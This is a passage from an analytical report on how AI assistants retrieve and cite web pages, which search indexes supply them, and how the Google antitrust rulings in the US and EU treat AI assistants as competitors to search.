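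Google's advantage in obtaining pages may matter more than its click records. Jing (2026), in *Google Isn't Competing in AI on a Level Field*, notes that a publisher can block OpenAI's crawler without losing search traffic but would lose that traffic by blocking Googlebot, and that Google-Extended, the setting for refusing AI training, did not cover AI Overviews. Mehta found little evidence of how often websites admit Google and refuse others, and Google's head of search, Elizabeth Reid, testified that the practice was "not very common". Jing cites a Reuters Institute survey in which a large majority of major news publishers blocked OpenAI's crawlers. Both Reid and Jing may be right, because major news publishers are a tiny fraction of all websites. They are also a source of the carefully edited text that developers most want, so rivals could still end up with worse training data even if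 few websites block them.

### Models that practise on a search engine

Since 2025, researchers have published methods that use reinforcement learning to train a model to search well. The model attempts a question many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in the better attempts more likely. If the attempts use one company's search engine, the model could adapt to how that engine works.

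*DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with seven billion parameters to answer questions by searching the live web. For each question, the model could send a query, receive the title, address and a short extract for a fixed number of results, such as ten, and choose pages to open. It could use these tools up to ten times before answering, and was scored on how closely its answer matched the known one. The researchers removed questions that the model could already answer from memory, so that it had to learn to search. Because they also excluded the search results from the text that training reinforced, the model learned only how to phrase queries, which results to open and when to stop, not how to reproduce the pages it retrieved.

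An engine's ranking could still affect the habits a model learns in training. If the first result usually leads to a good score, the model will learn to open the first result. Zheng and colleagues took their questions from four public collections whose answers come largely from Wikipedia, which gives the model another reason to settle on one kind of source. They did not train a second copy of the model with another engine, so they could not test whether any such habit depends on which engine the model used.

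Zheng and colleagues argue that training on real search results matters. Several earlier systems had trained on a fixed collection of documents, which is cleaner and more predictable than the web. On a test whose questions often need information from outside Wikipedia, the model trained on the live web answered 72.8% correctly. R1-Searcher, trained on a fixed collection, reached 65.6% when it was allowed to search the web with Bing. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to training on noisy and irregular pages. But the systems also differed in other ways. R1-Searcher limited its searches to Wikipedia and always summarised the first three results, while the newer model chose its own pages.

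Training a model on a live search engine takes many searches. Each training step in *DeepResearcher* involved 4,096 attempts, which at ten tool uses each could mean more than 40,000 requests. The researchers ran into limits on how many searches a supplier would accept per second, and they stored results for reuse partly because services such as Google's were expensive. *ZeroSearch* (2025) avoids the expense by having a second language model write the search results. One training run of about 12 hours needed some 64,000 searches, and buying them from Google through a reseller would have cost far more than running the substitute. This removes the search company from training, but the model then practises on results based on whatever the substitute learned from its own training data.

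Google and Microsoft have their own indexes and do not have to buy searches, so they can presumably run this kind of training more cheaply than developers without an index. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much any of these companies depend on it. OpenAI has acknowledged using reinforcement learning for its Deep Research agent but has not published the details. The academic results give some reason to think that a model can work with a different search engine from the one it was trained with. R1-Searcher was trained on a fixed collection and still did 12 percentage points better on the web than Search-o1, which relied on written instructions instead of such training. If that holds for larger models, a developer could train with one engine and switch to another, and the choice of engine would matter most when the assistant answers a user.

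## How AI assistants retrieve web pages, and whose index they use

When someone asks an AI assistant about the Sunday ferry to Eigg, grounding the answer in web pages takes several steps, from deciding to search to attaching links. The search supplier controls the index lookup, and the assistant's developer controls most of the other steps. Two assistants that use the same index can therefore give different answers, and a developer can switch suppliers without users noticing.

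### From the question to the cited answer

The developer's software determines whether to search at all. Google sells business customers a feature that does this for them. Gokturk (2024), a vice president at Google Cloud, said the feature would use either Google Search results or the model's training data, depending on the request, to balance quality against cost. A new supplier would affect this step mainly through its price, because a developer who pays more per search has a reason to search less often.

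AI assistants often answer without searching the web. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) collected daily answers to 651 questions about US home internet services between June and September 2026. ChatGPT cited no page in 31% of its answers. The researchers later sent the same questions again in a way that let them see the searches behind each answer. The questions ChatGPT answered without searching had usually received answers without citations in the original collection too. All the ChatGPT figures come from GPT-5.4 nano, a small model accessed through OpenAI's programming interface (API), so the consumer app may behave differently.

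Next, the model rewrites the question. In these tests, ChatGPT turned each question into about four keyword queries and kept 43% of the user's words. It added the current year to 23% of its queries and a brand the user had not mentioned to 28%. Gemini wrote about three fuller questions that stayed closer to the original. ChatGPT's added brands came largely from memory. If it recommended a brand when asked without search, that brand appeared in its queries 67% of the time, compared with 11% otherwise. What a model learned in training can therefore influence which pages it finds later, and changing supplier would not remove that influence.

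Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded how the ChatGPT website handled 80 questions that people had put to other AI systems. GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast setting, ran about 1.5 search queries per answer. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a slower one, ran almost 12 over about three rounds. More than half of its queries after the first round contained "site:", which restricts a search to one website. In those queries ChatGPT chooses the website instead of the search supplier, but the supplier still determines which of that site's pages are in the index. The two newest Instant settings searched only in English for about two-thirds of the questions asked in Chinese, which probably favours English-language sources whichever index is used.

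A change of supplier would matter most at the third step, the call to the index. The supplier's crawler and ranking determine whether the assistant finds the ferry operator's winter timetable, how recent the copy is and how high it ranks. All 22,315 citations that Chen and Koudas checked were to pages that ChatGPT's searches had returned. The supplier may not control the final order, however, because one ChatGPT search sends several queries and returns a single merged list, which OpenAI's software may have reordered.

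The software then selects passages from these pages for the model to read. Perplexity told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that it retrieves extracts, ranks them and passes them to a language model. Another witness said Microsoft's Copilot relies heavily on the order in which Bing ranks the results. Extract length may also matter. Jiang and colleagues found that 17% of the extracts GPT-5.5 Instant cited had at least 500 characters, compared with 2% of those it did not cite. Longer extracts may be more useful because they contain a complete answer, or they may come from kinds of site that the model cites more often. If length itself helps, a new supplier that returned longer extracts could change the answers even if it found the same pages.

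The order in which a model receives its sources can affect which ones it uses in its answer. Chen and Koudas gave two models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated the order. ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last, while the order made almost no difference to Gemini's. A search supplier's ranking can therefore influence some models' answers even after the right pages have been retrieved. Some of the content in answers does not come from the search. In 46% of cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the question had not mentioned, no cited page named that brand.

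Finally, the model attaches citations. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three, so readers see only a small part of what it retrieved. It cited 44% of the pages at the top of its list, but only 3.5% of those ranked between 11th and 20th. Chen and Koudas note that early studies of AI search engines found many citations to pages that did not support the text they were cited for.

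### FastSearch and the results Google sells

Google grounds its Gemini models with FastSearch instead of its full search system. FastSearch retrieves fewer documents and returns a short ranked list more quickly, relying on signals from RankEmbed, the model that matches pages to queries by meaning. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that FastSearch's results are lower in quality than Google Search's and called them "less reliable". That finding rests on testimony that Google's head of search, Elizabeth Reid, gave while Google was resisting an order to share FastSearch results, so Google had a reason to play down their value.

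The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a trial exhibit containing notes of a private conversation, supports Reid. In it, Nayak tells Google's own expert that RankEmbed is extremely fast and works well on common queries but can perform poorly on rare ones. This weakness matters for grounding because language models are also least reliable on obscure subjects, so a model's memory and its search results may both be poor for the same question. Neither source measures how often this happens.

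Outside companies can buy grounding through Vertex AI, part of Google's cloud business. They receive information drawn from the search results but not the ranked list, a limit that Google says protects its intellectual property. The service became generally available in May 2024. Reid, Amiga and Kubik (2024), in *[Launched] Search grounding for Vertex AI*, an internal email thread, reported that more than a thousand customers had signed up in the preceding month or so. The feature worked with the version of Gemini that Google offered through its cloud, so customers who used it at launch also used Google's model.

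The Gemini app also uses Vertex, but it can draw on parts of other Search features too, including the Knowledge Graph, a database of five billion people, places and things and the connections between them. Outside companies that buy grounding from Google don't get this, so their service is weaker than that of Google's own assistant. The court declined to make Google supply FastSearch results to rivals.

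In AI Overviews, by contrast, a language model summarises the results that Google Search returns for the query, and the court found that Google does not use FastSearch for its results page. Google therefore has at least two ways of choosing sources for AI answers, and evidence about one may not apply to the other.

### Which index each assistant uses

Most of the firm evidence about suppliers comes from testimony in the US case, which ended in May 2025, and the rest comes from press reporting. The Star's *OpenAI would buy Google's Chrome, exec testifies at trial* (2025) identified Bing as a source for ChatGPT, although OpenAI's witness, Nick Turley, did not name the supplier. In August 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI also used Google results bought from SerpApi, a company that collects them through automated searches. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against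 SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) lists Perplexity as a SerpApi customer. TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that Claude appeared to use Brave, after Anthropic added Brave to its published list of companies that process its data.

| Assistant or feature | Established in the US case | Reported in the press |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Google, through Vertex and FastSearch | |
| AI Overviews | Google Search results | |
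| Copilot | Bing, for some queries | |
| Meta AI | Google supplies a search API for grounding Meta's models | |
| ChatGPT | An outside supplier, plus an index that OpenAI was building | Bing; Google results through SerpApi |
| Perplexity | Its own index, built for $10 million | SerpApi customer |
| Claude | | Brave |

The entry for ChatGPT is the most likely to have changed. OpenAI's first target was to answer 80% of its search traffic from its own index, and Turley said building a good index would take several years. The entry for Perplexity does not show how much Perplexity relies on scraped results, because a customer list does not show what a customer uses the service for.

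On this evidence, Google supplies search results to Meta as well as to its own products, and some of its results may reach rivals through scrapers. Brave, which few people use directly, may influence the answers of one of the largest assistants.

### Who can buy search results

OpenAI approached Google in July 2024 about becoming a customer, after having trouble with its existing supplier. On 15 August, OpenAI's Michelle Fradin followed up in the email *OpenAI and Google Search API* (2024), asking to use Google's search API in ChatGPT and in SearchGPT, a temporary prototype. The Star quotes OpenAI as telling Google that access "would enable us to provide a better product to users". Google declined that month. Fortune reported that Google had already struck a similar deal with Meta.

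The court record confirms that OpenAI made the request, that Google refused it and that Google supplied Meta, but it doesn't establish why Google treated the two companies differently. ChatGPT competes with Google Search to answer the same questions, so Google had an obvious commercial reason to refuse. Meta's assistant competes too, but at the time of the hearing Google estimated that Meta's assistant received about a sixth as many daily queries as ChatGPT.

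Developers who could not get Google's results often bought Microsoft's through the Bing Search APIs, which returned a list of results for each query that they could use in their own software. In May 2025 Microsoft gave 90 days' notice that it would withdraw the APIs. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Search APIs To Retire August 11, 2025* quotes the company's notice that existing instances would stop working and new customers could no longer sign up. Larger partners such as DuckDuckGo were reportedly unaffected, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs*.

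Microsoft recommended a replacement called Grounding with Bing Search, part of its service for building AI agents. PPC Land calculated that it cost between 40% and 483% more, and described the change as a move from supplying raw search data to supplying results that AI has already processed. Google's Vertex service has a similar design. Small developers can still buy grounding from either company, but they are less able to inspect the results, reorder them or combine them with another supplier's. This gives the two companies some control over which passages are selected, as well as over the index.

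Scrapers such as SerpApi offer another way to get search results. SerpApi sends Google automated searches that look like those of ordinary users and sells the results. It has about 42 employees and, according to Novaknown, revenue of a few million dollars. Google sued it under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, arguing in effect that its system for blocking scrapers was such a lock.

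Google's difficulty in suing SerpApi over search scraping is that it does not own most of what appears in its results. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed its DMCA claims in July 2026, ruling that getting past a block on public search results does not by itself violate the law's rules on copyright protection (Southern, 2026, *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*). Google had not plausibly alleged that its system operated with the authority of the content's owners (Law360, *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*). Google filed a new complaint in August to address this (Southern, 2026, *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*), but Gonzalez Rogers dismissed it on 9 November and gave Google 21 days to amend it again (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*).

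Google has a reasonable complaint, since it pays to crawl and rank the web and SerpApi sells the results. Google's ordinary contracts forbid licensed partners to scrape its results, and Microsoft restricts its own partners in similar ways. But Google also built its index by copying other people's pages, and Stan (2026), in *Court tosses Google's DMCA suit against scraper SerpApi*, pointed out that pursuing the case could expose that practice to challenge. The rulings do not require Google to allow scraping, so it can keep trying to block scrapers. An assistant that depends on scraped results could lose access to them without warning.

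### How closely citations match ordinary search results

Most studies find that AI assistants don't simply take their sources from Google's first page. Chen and Koudas took the search queries that ChatGPT had written and ran them on Google and Bing within a day or two. Of the pages ChatGPT had retrieved, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 results and 99% from Bing's top 30. However, about half of the retrieved pages came from websites that did appear in Google's top 50.

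Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern on the ChatGPT website, though with more overlap. For each question, they collected about 43 Google results through SerpApi and also ran the question through OpenAI's API. Together, the two sources contained 26% of the pages and 49% of the websites that GPT-5.5 Instant cited.

Overlap is higher for AI Overviews. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared them with the first five ordinary results for medical questions. The Overviews cited 44% of those results, and about 27% of the pages they cited were in the top five. The ordinary results came more often from academic health systems and government health services, while the Overviews cited commercial health publishers more often. One company supplied both sets of sources on the same page, so a shared index did not produce the same selection.

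Assistants also differ from each other in the pages they cite. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) recorded 528 pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity cited on one day in June. Only 19 were cited by more than one engine, and none by all four. The sample was small, as only ten prompts had results from every engine. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that the sources AI systems used overlapped little with Google's top ten results, even when compared by website rather than by page. For questions about little-known companies or products, the AI systems tended to share a concentrated set of sources.

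Different sources can give the same information. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises a study by Kirsten and colleagues in which five AI search systems covered about as many topics as Google's ordinary results while retrieving pages in very different ways. For a ferry time, it matters little whether the assistant cites the operator or the tourist board if both are correct. The choice of source matters more for medical advice or product recommendations, where sources differ in their standards and interests.

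Assistants differ in the kinds of sites they cite, so results for one assistant, or for one type of question, are a poor guide to the rest. Another study summarised in *User First Intelligence* found that AI search engines favoured independent reviews and media over companies' own websites. In Chen and Koudas's data, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the internet providers' own sites, whereas 83% of Gemini's went to third parties, including 13% to Reddit.

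### How concentrated the citations are

Researchers also measure what share of an assistant's citations goes to its most-cited websites. *Scoring With the Engine* reports this share for the top ten sites, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports it for the top 25.

| | Top 10 sites, *Scoring With the Engine* | Top 25 sites, *Synthetic Sources?* |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Copilot | 33.3% | 15.6% |
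| Google (Gemini in the second study) | 33.8% | 27.9% |
| Perplexity | 30.7% | 31.6% |

Copilot's share is less than half as large in the second study, even though that study counts 25 sites rather than ten. These figures therefore depend heavily on the questions asked and cannot be used to rank assistants by concentration. Both studies suggest that a few dozen sites commonly receive around a third of the citations, while most sites receive very few. In *Synthetic Sources?*, between 72% and 88% of the sites that each assistant cited had no more than two citations.

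Assistants in China differ much more. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that 20 sites received 71% of the citations from Wenxin, Baidu's assistant, but only 21% of those from DeepSeek. Baijiahao, Baidu's own publishing platform, received 20% of Wenxin's citations. Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, cited ByteDance's news platform Toutiao most often, with 13.6% of its citations, while ChatGPT's most-cited source was Wikipedia, with 3.2%.

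An assistant whose owner also runs a publishing platform may therefore cite that platform heavily. The company might be favouring its own service deliberately, or its search system might have better access to pages on its own platform. Citation counts cannot distinguish these explanations. Better access would still give the company a form of control over sources, because rival platforms would depend on its access to them.

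### What overlap can show about cause

An assistant can depend on Google's index even when few of the pages it cites appear in Google's top results. Google supplies Gemini's search results, yet 93% of the pages that Gemini cited in Chen and Koudas's tests were missing from Google's top 50, even for the queries Gemini had written itself. Low overlap with Google therefore cannot establish that ChatGPT uses another supplier, nor can its tiny overlap with Bing show that it has stopped using Bing.

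Part of the difference comes from ordinary variation between runs. When Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT the same question twice on the same day, the two answers had only 15% of their cited pages in common. Jiang and colleagues found that about 29% of the pages GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved in any two runs appeared in both. Comparisons with Google should account for this, because an assistant whose sources vary so much between runs cannot closely match another system's. But the overlap with Google in the first study was far below 15%, so variation does not account for all of the gap.

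Comparing top results also reveals little about the underlying index. A page that Google ranks 300th is absent from its top 50 but still in its index, and an assistant using that index could find the page with a different query or ranking method. Google's decisions about what to crawl could therefore limit what the assistant finds even if the overlap score is low. High overlap is also ambiguous, since two independent engines may both choose the ferry operator's timetable because it is the best page.

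Chen and Koudas have better evidence that retrieval matters. For pages on the same website, the record of which pages ChatGPT retrieved, and how high it ranked them, explained 32% of the variation in citations. Page features, such as length and how closely the page matched the question, explained 2.8%. Some of this relationship is automatic, since ChatGPT cites only what it has retrieved. The retrieval record also combines the model's choice of queries with the supplier's index and ranking, so the 32% does not measure the supplier's influence.

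Existing studies provide strong evidence that ChatGPT does not copy Google's first page, but they do not show how much its answers would change with a different index. An experiment could measure this by keeping the model, the questions and the rewritten queries fixed while switching between Google, Bing and Brave. Researchers would need to repeat each run several times and compare the content of the answers as well as the links.

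## Whether AI assistants weaken or extend Google's position

ChatGPT competes with Google to answer people's questions, but its maker, OpenAI, has also tried to buy Google's search results. Some observers see well-funded assistants as the first serious threat to Google in decades, and conclude that heavy regulation is unnecessary and could do harm. Others think Google is using its index, its data and its strong position on phones and browsers to take the lead in AI answers. Both groups draw on the same US ruling, by a judge who had changed his mind about AI.

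### How the judge changed his view

When Judge Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law, he did not expect AI to restore competition. "AI may someday fundamentally alter search, but not anytime soon," he wrote. He reasoned that AI could not replace crawling, indexing and ranking, so a newcomer still faced most of the old barriers. *US judge bets AI arms race will displace Google search monopoly* (Vasant, 2025) quotes that prediction alongside his later opinion.

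In his September 2025 remedies ruling against Google, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". No witness at the 2023 trial had described AI products as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing focused on that threat. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had testified at the trial that Silicon Valley treated internet search as its "biggest no fly zone" for venture funding. By 2025, companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that could compete with search.

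Mehta still found that AI assistants were not close to replacing search engines, though he now thought they might one day do so. That possibility led him to extend the judgment to AI, so Google may not use exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app. But it also made him more cautious, and was one of his reasons for refusing to ban Google's payments for default placement. He promised to reconsider that refusal if competition did not recover.

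Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to overturn the decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026.

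### Usage in 2025 and 2026

The usage figures in Mehta's 2025 opinion were evidence both that AI assistants weaken Google's position and that they extend it. Google estimated that, as of 28 March 2025, ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, Meta AI more than 200 million, the Gemini app about 140 million, Grok 75 million, DeepSeek 50 million and Perplexity 30 million. By these estimates, ChatGPT received about 71% of the queries to the six assistants and Gemini about 8%. OpenAI put its own share of the US market at about 85% in December 2024.

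Eddy Cue of Apple testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, and Mehta thought assistants might be the reason. Apple earns billions of dollars a year from Google for default placement, so it had an interest in persuading the court that search was already competitive. Google's US queries had risen by 1.5% to 2% since it introduced AI Overviews in 2024. Neither change has a proven cause. Some Safari users may have moved to Google's own app, and Google's queries might have grown without AI Overviews.

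These figures are now about 20 months old, and the market has changed a great deal since.

| | In the 2025 ruling | Latest figures from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion queries a day (March 2025) | 1.2 billion users a week (November) |
| Gemini app | 140 million queries a day (March 2025) | 1 billion users (October) |
| Google Search | US queries up 1.5% to 2% since AI Overviews | Fastest annual growth in queries for five years (third quarter) |
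| ChatGPT's share among assistants | About 85% in the US (December 2024) | Below 50% (June) |

The ChatGPT figure comes from Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products and said that ChatGPT had gained 200 million weekly users in two months, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The two figures of 1.2 billion match by coincidence, since one counts queries and the other people. The Google figures come from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), which does not give the period over which Google counts Gemini's users. The share below 50% comes from Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) and may not use the same measure as OpenAI's 85%, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

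Fry also said that ChatGPT's "search-like" queries had reached about 20% of Google's volume. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, gives two slightly different definitions of such queries, one covering any request that people would once have taken to a search engine and the other covering each question that makes ChatGPT search the web.

The definition matters when Fry's figure is compared with earlier ones. The CMA's UK figures for June 2025 cover all of ChatGPT's queries and the small share that led to a web search. They imply that this share equalled 0.5% to 1.5% of Google's volume. If Fry counts only questions that trigger a web search, ChatGPT's use as a search tool has grown more than tenfold in 17 months, assuming that the UK resembles the rest of the world. If he uses the broader definition, growth was slower, because in 2025 ChatGPT answered many such questions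 without searching the web.

Google's queries have grown over the same period, so the two services may be expanding together because people ask more questions. Part of Google's growth may also come from how people use its AI features. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that Pichai said AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional searches. If Google counts each follow-up question in AI Mode as a new query, some of the growth reflects longer conversations.

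### The disruption argument

One argument for leaving the market alone is that ChatGPT did not need the default deals that protected Google's monopoly. It reached hundreds of millions of people because they sought it out as a new product. OpenAI could also raise money that earlier challengers could not.

*Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian US think tank, argues that innovation opened the search market to competition before the courts could. The case against Google began in 2020 and is still under appeal. According to the commentary, by the time the court ordered Google to help rival search engines, no company was likely to build a conventional one. Regulation designed for the old market could then impose costs without producing competitors.

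Another think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), makes a legal case that does not depend on AI. ITIF's *Breakdown, Not Breakup* supports Mehta's decisions to ban exclusive contracts and not to break Google up, but argues that he needed stronger grounds for ordering Google to share data. In ITIF's view, the court should have separated the scale Google gained by having a better product from the scale it gained unlawfully. Google also stressed competition from AI in its response to the 2025 ruling, according to PPC Land. Its appeal rests on a broader claim, quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026), that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws".

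Assistants have mostly taken questions that earn Google little money, which weakens the disruption argument. Mehta found in 2025 that people rarely used assistants for navigational queries, which look for a particular website, and that assistants had not taken commercial queries from search engines. Advertisers pay for commercial queries, so an assistant could answer many questions about history and homework without reducing Google's ability to outbid rivals. Mehta expected AI companies to move into commercial queries, but Google's accounts show little sign of damage so far. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported that revenue from Search and related services rose by 17% in the second quarter of 2026. It rose by 12% in the third quarter, to $63.35 billion.

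TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) linked the fall in the share price after the third-quarter results to the difficulty of making money from AI search. Slower revenue growth alongside faster query growth fits that explanation, but one quarter is too little to establish a trend. Investors were also disappointed by the fall in Alphabet's net income, which came largely from losses on its shareholdings in other companies, according to Xinhua.

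Vasant accepts that antitrust cases take years but warns that if the judge waits to see whether AI defeats Google and it does not, smaller competitors may have disappeared by the time he acts. Reason draws the opposite conclusion from the same delay. Which of them is right depends on whether a mistaken intervention is easier to undo than the loss of a competitor, which the usage figures do not measure.

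Google has also described assistants differently depending on what was at stake. In the United States it pointed to them as competition. According to PPC Land, which describes the European Commission's full reasoning for its July 2026 order on search data, Google argued in Brussels that assistants with search functions are not search engines, saying that people use them for different purposes and that they cannot handle navigational queries. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because a product can compete for some searches without meeting the legal definition of a search engine. The Commission rejected Google's definition, so assistants are eligible for the shared data. But a regulator that treats ChatGPT as a search engine should also count it as a competitor when it measures Google's power.

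### The carry-over argument

The US plaintiffs told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in May 2025 that, without their proposed remedies, Google would use its search advantage to stifle competition in generative AI. The European Commission similarly says its data-sharing order is meant to stop Google's search advantage from extending to its assistants. The advantage could extend to assistants in four main ways.

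One of Google's advantages is money. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute argues in Tech Policy Press that language models are becoming cheap and interchangeable, so the winners will be companies that can afford to lose money on AI and have products to put it in. She notes that Mehta treated OpenAI's plan to raise $40 billion as a sign of healthy competition, although OpenAI expected to spend $115 billion more than it earned by 2029. Alphabet's operating income in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $40.58 billion, and about half its revenue came from Search. On this view, profits from Google's search monopoly pay for its position in the AI market even if no search data ever reaches Gemini.

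Google also has an advantage in distribution. It can place Gemini in its own browser, phone software and email, while rivals have to negotiate for space on other companies' devices. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), rival assistants on Android phones have only restricted access to important functions, such as starting by voice command and carrying out tasks in other apps, while Google's own services have full access. The Commission has ordered Google to open these functions, and users should see the change from July 2027. This advantage comes from Google's control of Android, so sharing search data would not remove it.

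The search index also helps Google, but this advantage is less exclusive than critics sometimes suggest. According to the legal news service MLex, Google's Elizabeth Reid testified that outside customers of Vertex receive the same web results as Gemini. They do not get the Knowledge Graph or OneBox, which supplies real-time data. Companies that Google refuses to supply, as it refused OpenAI, do not get the web results directly either.

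However, rivals may not need an index as large as Google's. A commentary in Tech Policy Press notes that, on the CMA's 2020 figures, Bing roughly matches Google on desktop computers with an index about a fifth of the size. It adds that FastSearch, which grounds Gemini, draws on a limited set of results. This argument is good for common questions but weaker for obscure ones, where a page missing from the smaller index may be the only source.

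The remaining route is search data, and the court and the Commission disagree about it. Gemini's weak position before its 2026 gains was evidence against the carry-over argument. Another article in Tech Policy Press concluded that Mehta was strongly influenced by Google's apparent inability to use its search dominance to boost its AI products quickly. In March 2025, despite Google's money, distribution and index, the Gemini app received less than an eighth as many queries as ChatGPT. That reason for leniency is weaker now that Google reports a billion Gemini users. But Gemini's growth doesn't show which of Google's advantages produced it, and better models could explain much of it.

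### Does search data make Gemini better?

Mehta and the Commission disagreed on whether search data gives Google's AI assistants an advantage. In September 2025, Mehta saw no proof that the data gave Google better AI answers, and no "distinct advantage" for Gemini in factuality or on other technical benchmarks. In July 2026, the Commission said that ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Vibe had innovative language models but that Google's assistants were better at searching for and retrieving web content. It attributed this to the data Google had collected through Search, PPC Land reports.

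The plaintiffs had to justify their proposed remedies to Judge Mehta with evidence. Their expert Gregory Durrett told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that Google's advantages in search helped it build high-quality AI products, and that Google's side had understated how critically Gemini relied on Search for grounding. But Gemini's use of Search doesn't prove that its answers are better than those of an assistant using Bing. Mehta supported his own conclusion by citing his general findings on competition, including one that AI companies constantly jockey for the lead in quality. Those findings are better support for concluding that the plaintiffs had not proved an advantage than for concluding that none existed.

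The Commission did not have to prove that Gemini was better, since the law already obliged Google to share search data. It had requested information from Google many times and received more than 140 responses to its consultation, but these mostly concerned which data Google should share and how to protect privacy. As PPC Land reports it, the passage on Google's assistants gives a cause for their lead but no measurement of it. The Commission's public explanation is more cautious than the decision. It presents the order as a way to prevent Google's advantage from spreading to its assistants, while the decision treats the spread as a fact.

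Both conclusions could be correct, because they concern different things. A factuality benchmark tests a whole assistant, including the information its language model learned in training. The Commission's statement covers only how well an assistant finds material on the web. The following scores are invented to show how an assistant's factual accuracy and its search quality can differ.

| | Correct without search | Correct with search | Gain from search |
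|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 60% | 84% | 24 points |
| A rival assistant | 72% | 86% | 14 points |

Here the rival gives more accurate answers, which would fit the court's finding, but Gemini gains more from search, as the Commission says. A test of this kind would run each assistant with search on and off, using questions about common subjects, rare subjects and recent events. Even then, a larger gain for Gemini could come from Google's bigger index or better engineering, so it would not confirm that user data was the cause.

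The independent studies of search-enabled assistants do not settle the disagreement. Chen and Koudas, and Jiang and colleagues, recorded which pages assistants retrieved and cited but did not check whether the answers were accurate. Kirsten and colleagues came closer by comparing topic coverage, but that does not measure accuracy either. Chen and Koudas also provide some evidence against a simple version of the Commission's claim. If Google's click data helped Gemini by giving it the same ranking that searchers see, Gemini should often cite Google's top results, but it rarely did in their tests.

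Search data could still help Gemini through RankEmbed, and it probably helps AI Overviews more, because they draw on the full search engine. The court's evidence dates from spring 2025, and the Commission's decision came more than a year later, so Gemini may have gained an advantage in between.

### If another company replaced Google

Even if assistants displace Google, people could end up depending on another dominant company. That looked possible at the end of 2024, because OpenAI estimated that it had about 85% of the US market for assistants. An assistant's maker can also learn from the questions users ask, the answers they reject and the follow-ups they type, so the feedback loop that strengthened Google could start again. The loop might be weaker for assistants, because a user who reads a generated answer and leaves gives little sign of whether it was right, whereas a searcher's click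 shows which of ten pages looked best.

The fall in ChatGPT's share suggests that the market has not settled on one company. Hale attributes the fall to people increasingly choosing Gemini, so that share has gone at least partly to Google, whose dominance prompted the court case. This resembles Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, in which the leader imitates a challenger and regains its lead. Google followed ChatGPT with Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The model does not fit perfectly, because ChatGPT has kept gaining users while losing share.

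Two large assistants would give people more choice than one dominant search engine, though perhaps not much more variety in who selects their sources. PPC Land reports that one company, which the Commission does not name, is building a search engine to answer about 80% of its traffic from its own index and will buy results for the rest. OpenAI described the same target to the US court. An assistant that reached it would no longer depend on Google or Microsoft for most questions. But its owner would control the crawler, the ranking and the written answer, and so would have more influence over what the reader sees than a search engine that returns a list of links.

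A new leader could also use some of Google's distribution methods. By 2025 OpenAI had partnerships with Apple, Microsoft, T-Mobile, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, and Motorola had agreed to preload Perplexity's app on new phones. The US judgment restricts only Google's contracts, so it would not stop OpenAI from buying exclusive placement. Antitrust law could still apply if OpenAI became dominant, but a case like the one against Google would take years.

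## Defaults, payments and choice screens

A default is worth paying for because most people don't change it. A search typed into the browser of a new phone goes to whichever engine the phone maker or browser developer has chosen. The US court used the term "search access points" for address bars, home-screen search boxes and other places where people enter queries.

Google pays for these placements with a share of the advertising revenue from the searches they bring in. According to Mehta, it paid more than $26 billion in 2021, when its advertising revenue exceeded $146 billion. The contracts covered half of US queries, and another 20% came through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, where Google sets its own engine as the default without paying anyone. The remaining 30% or so came through other channels.

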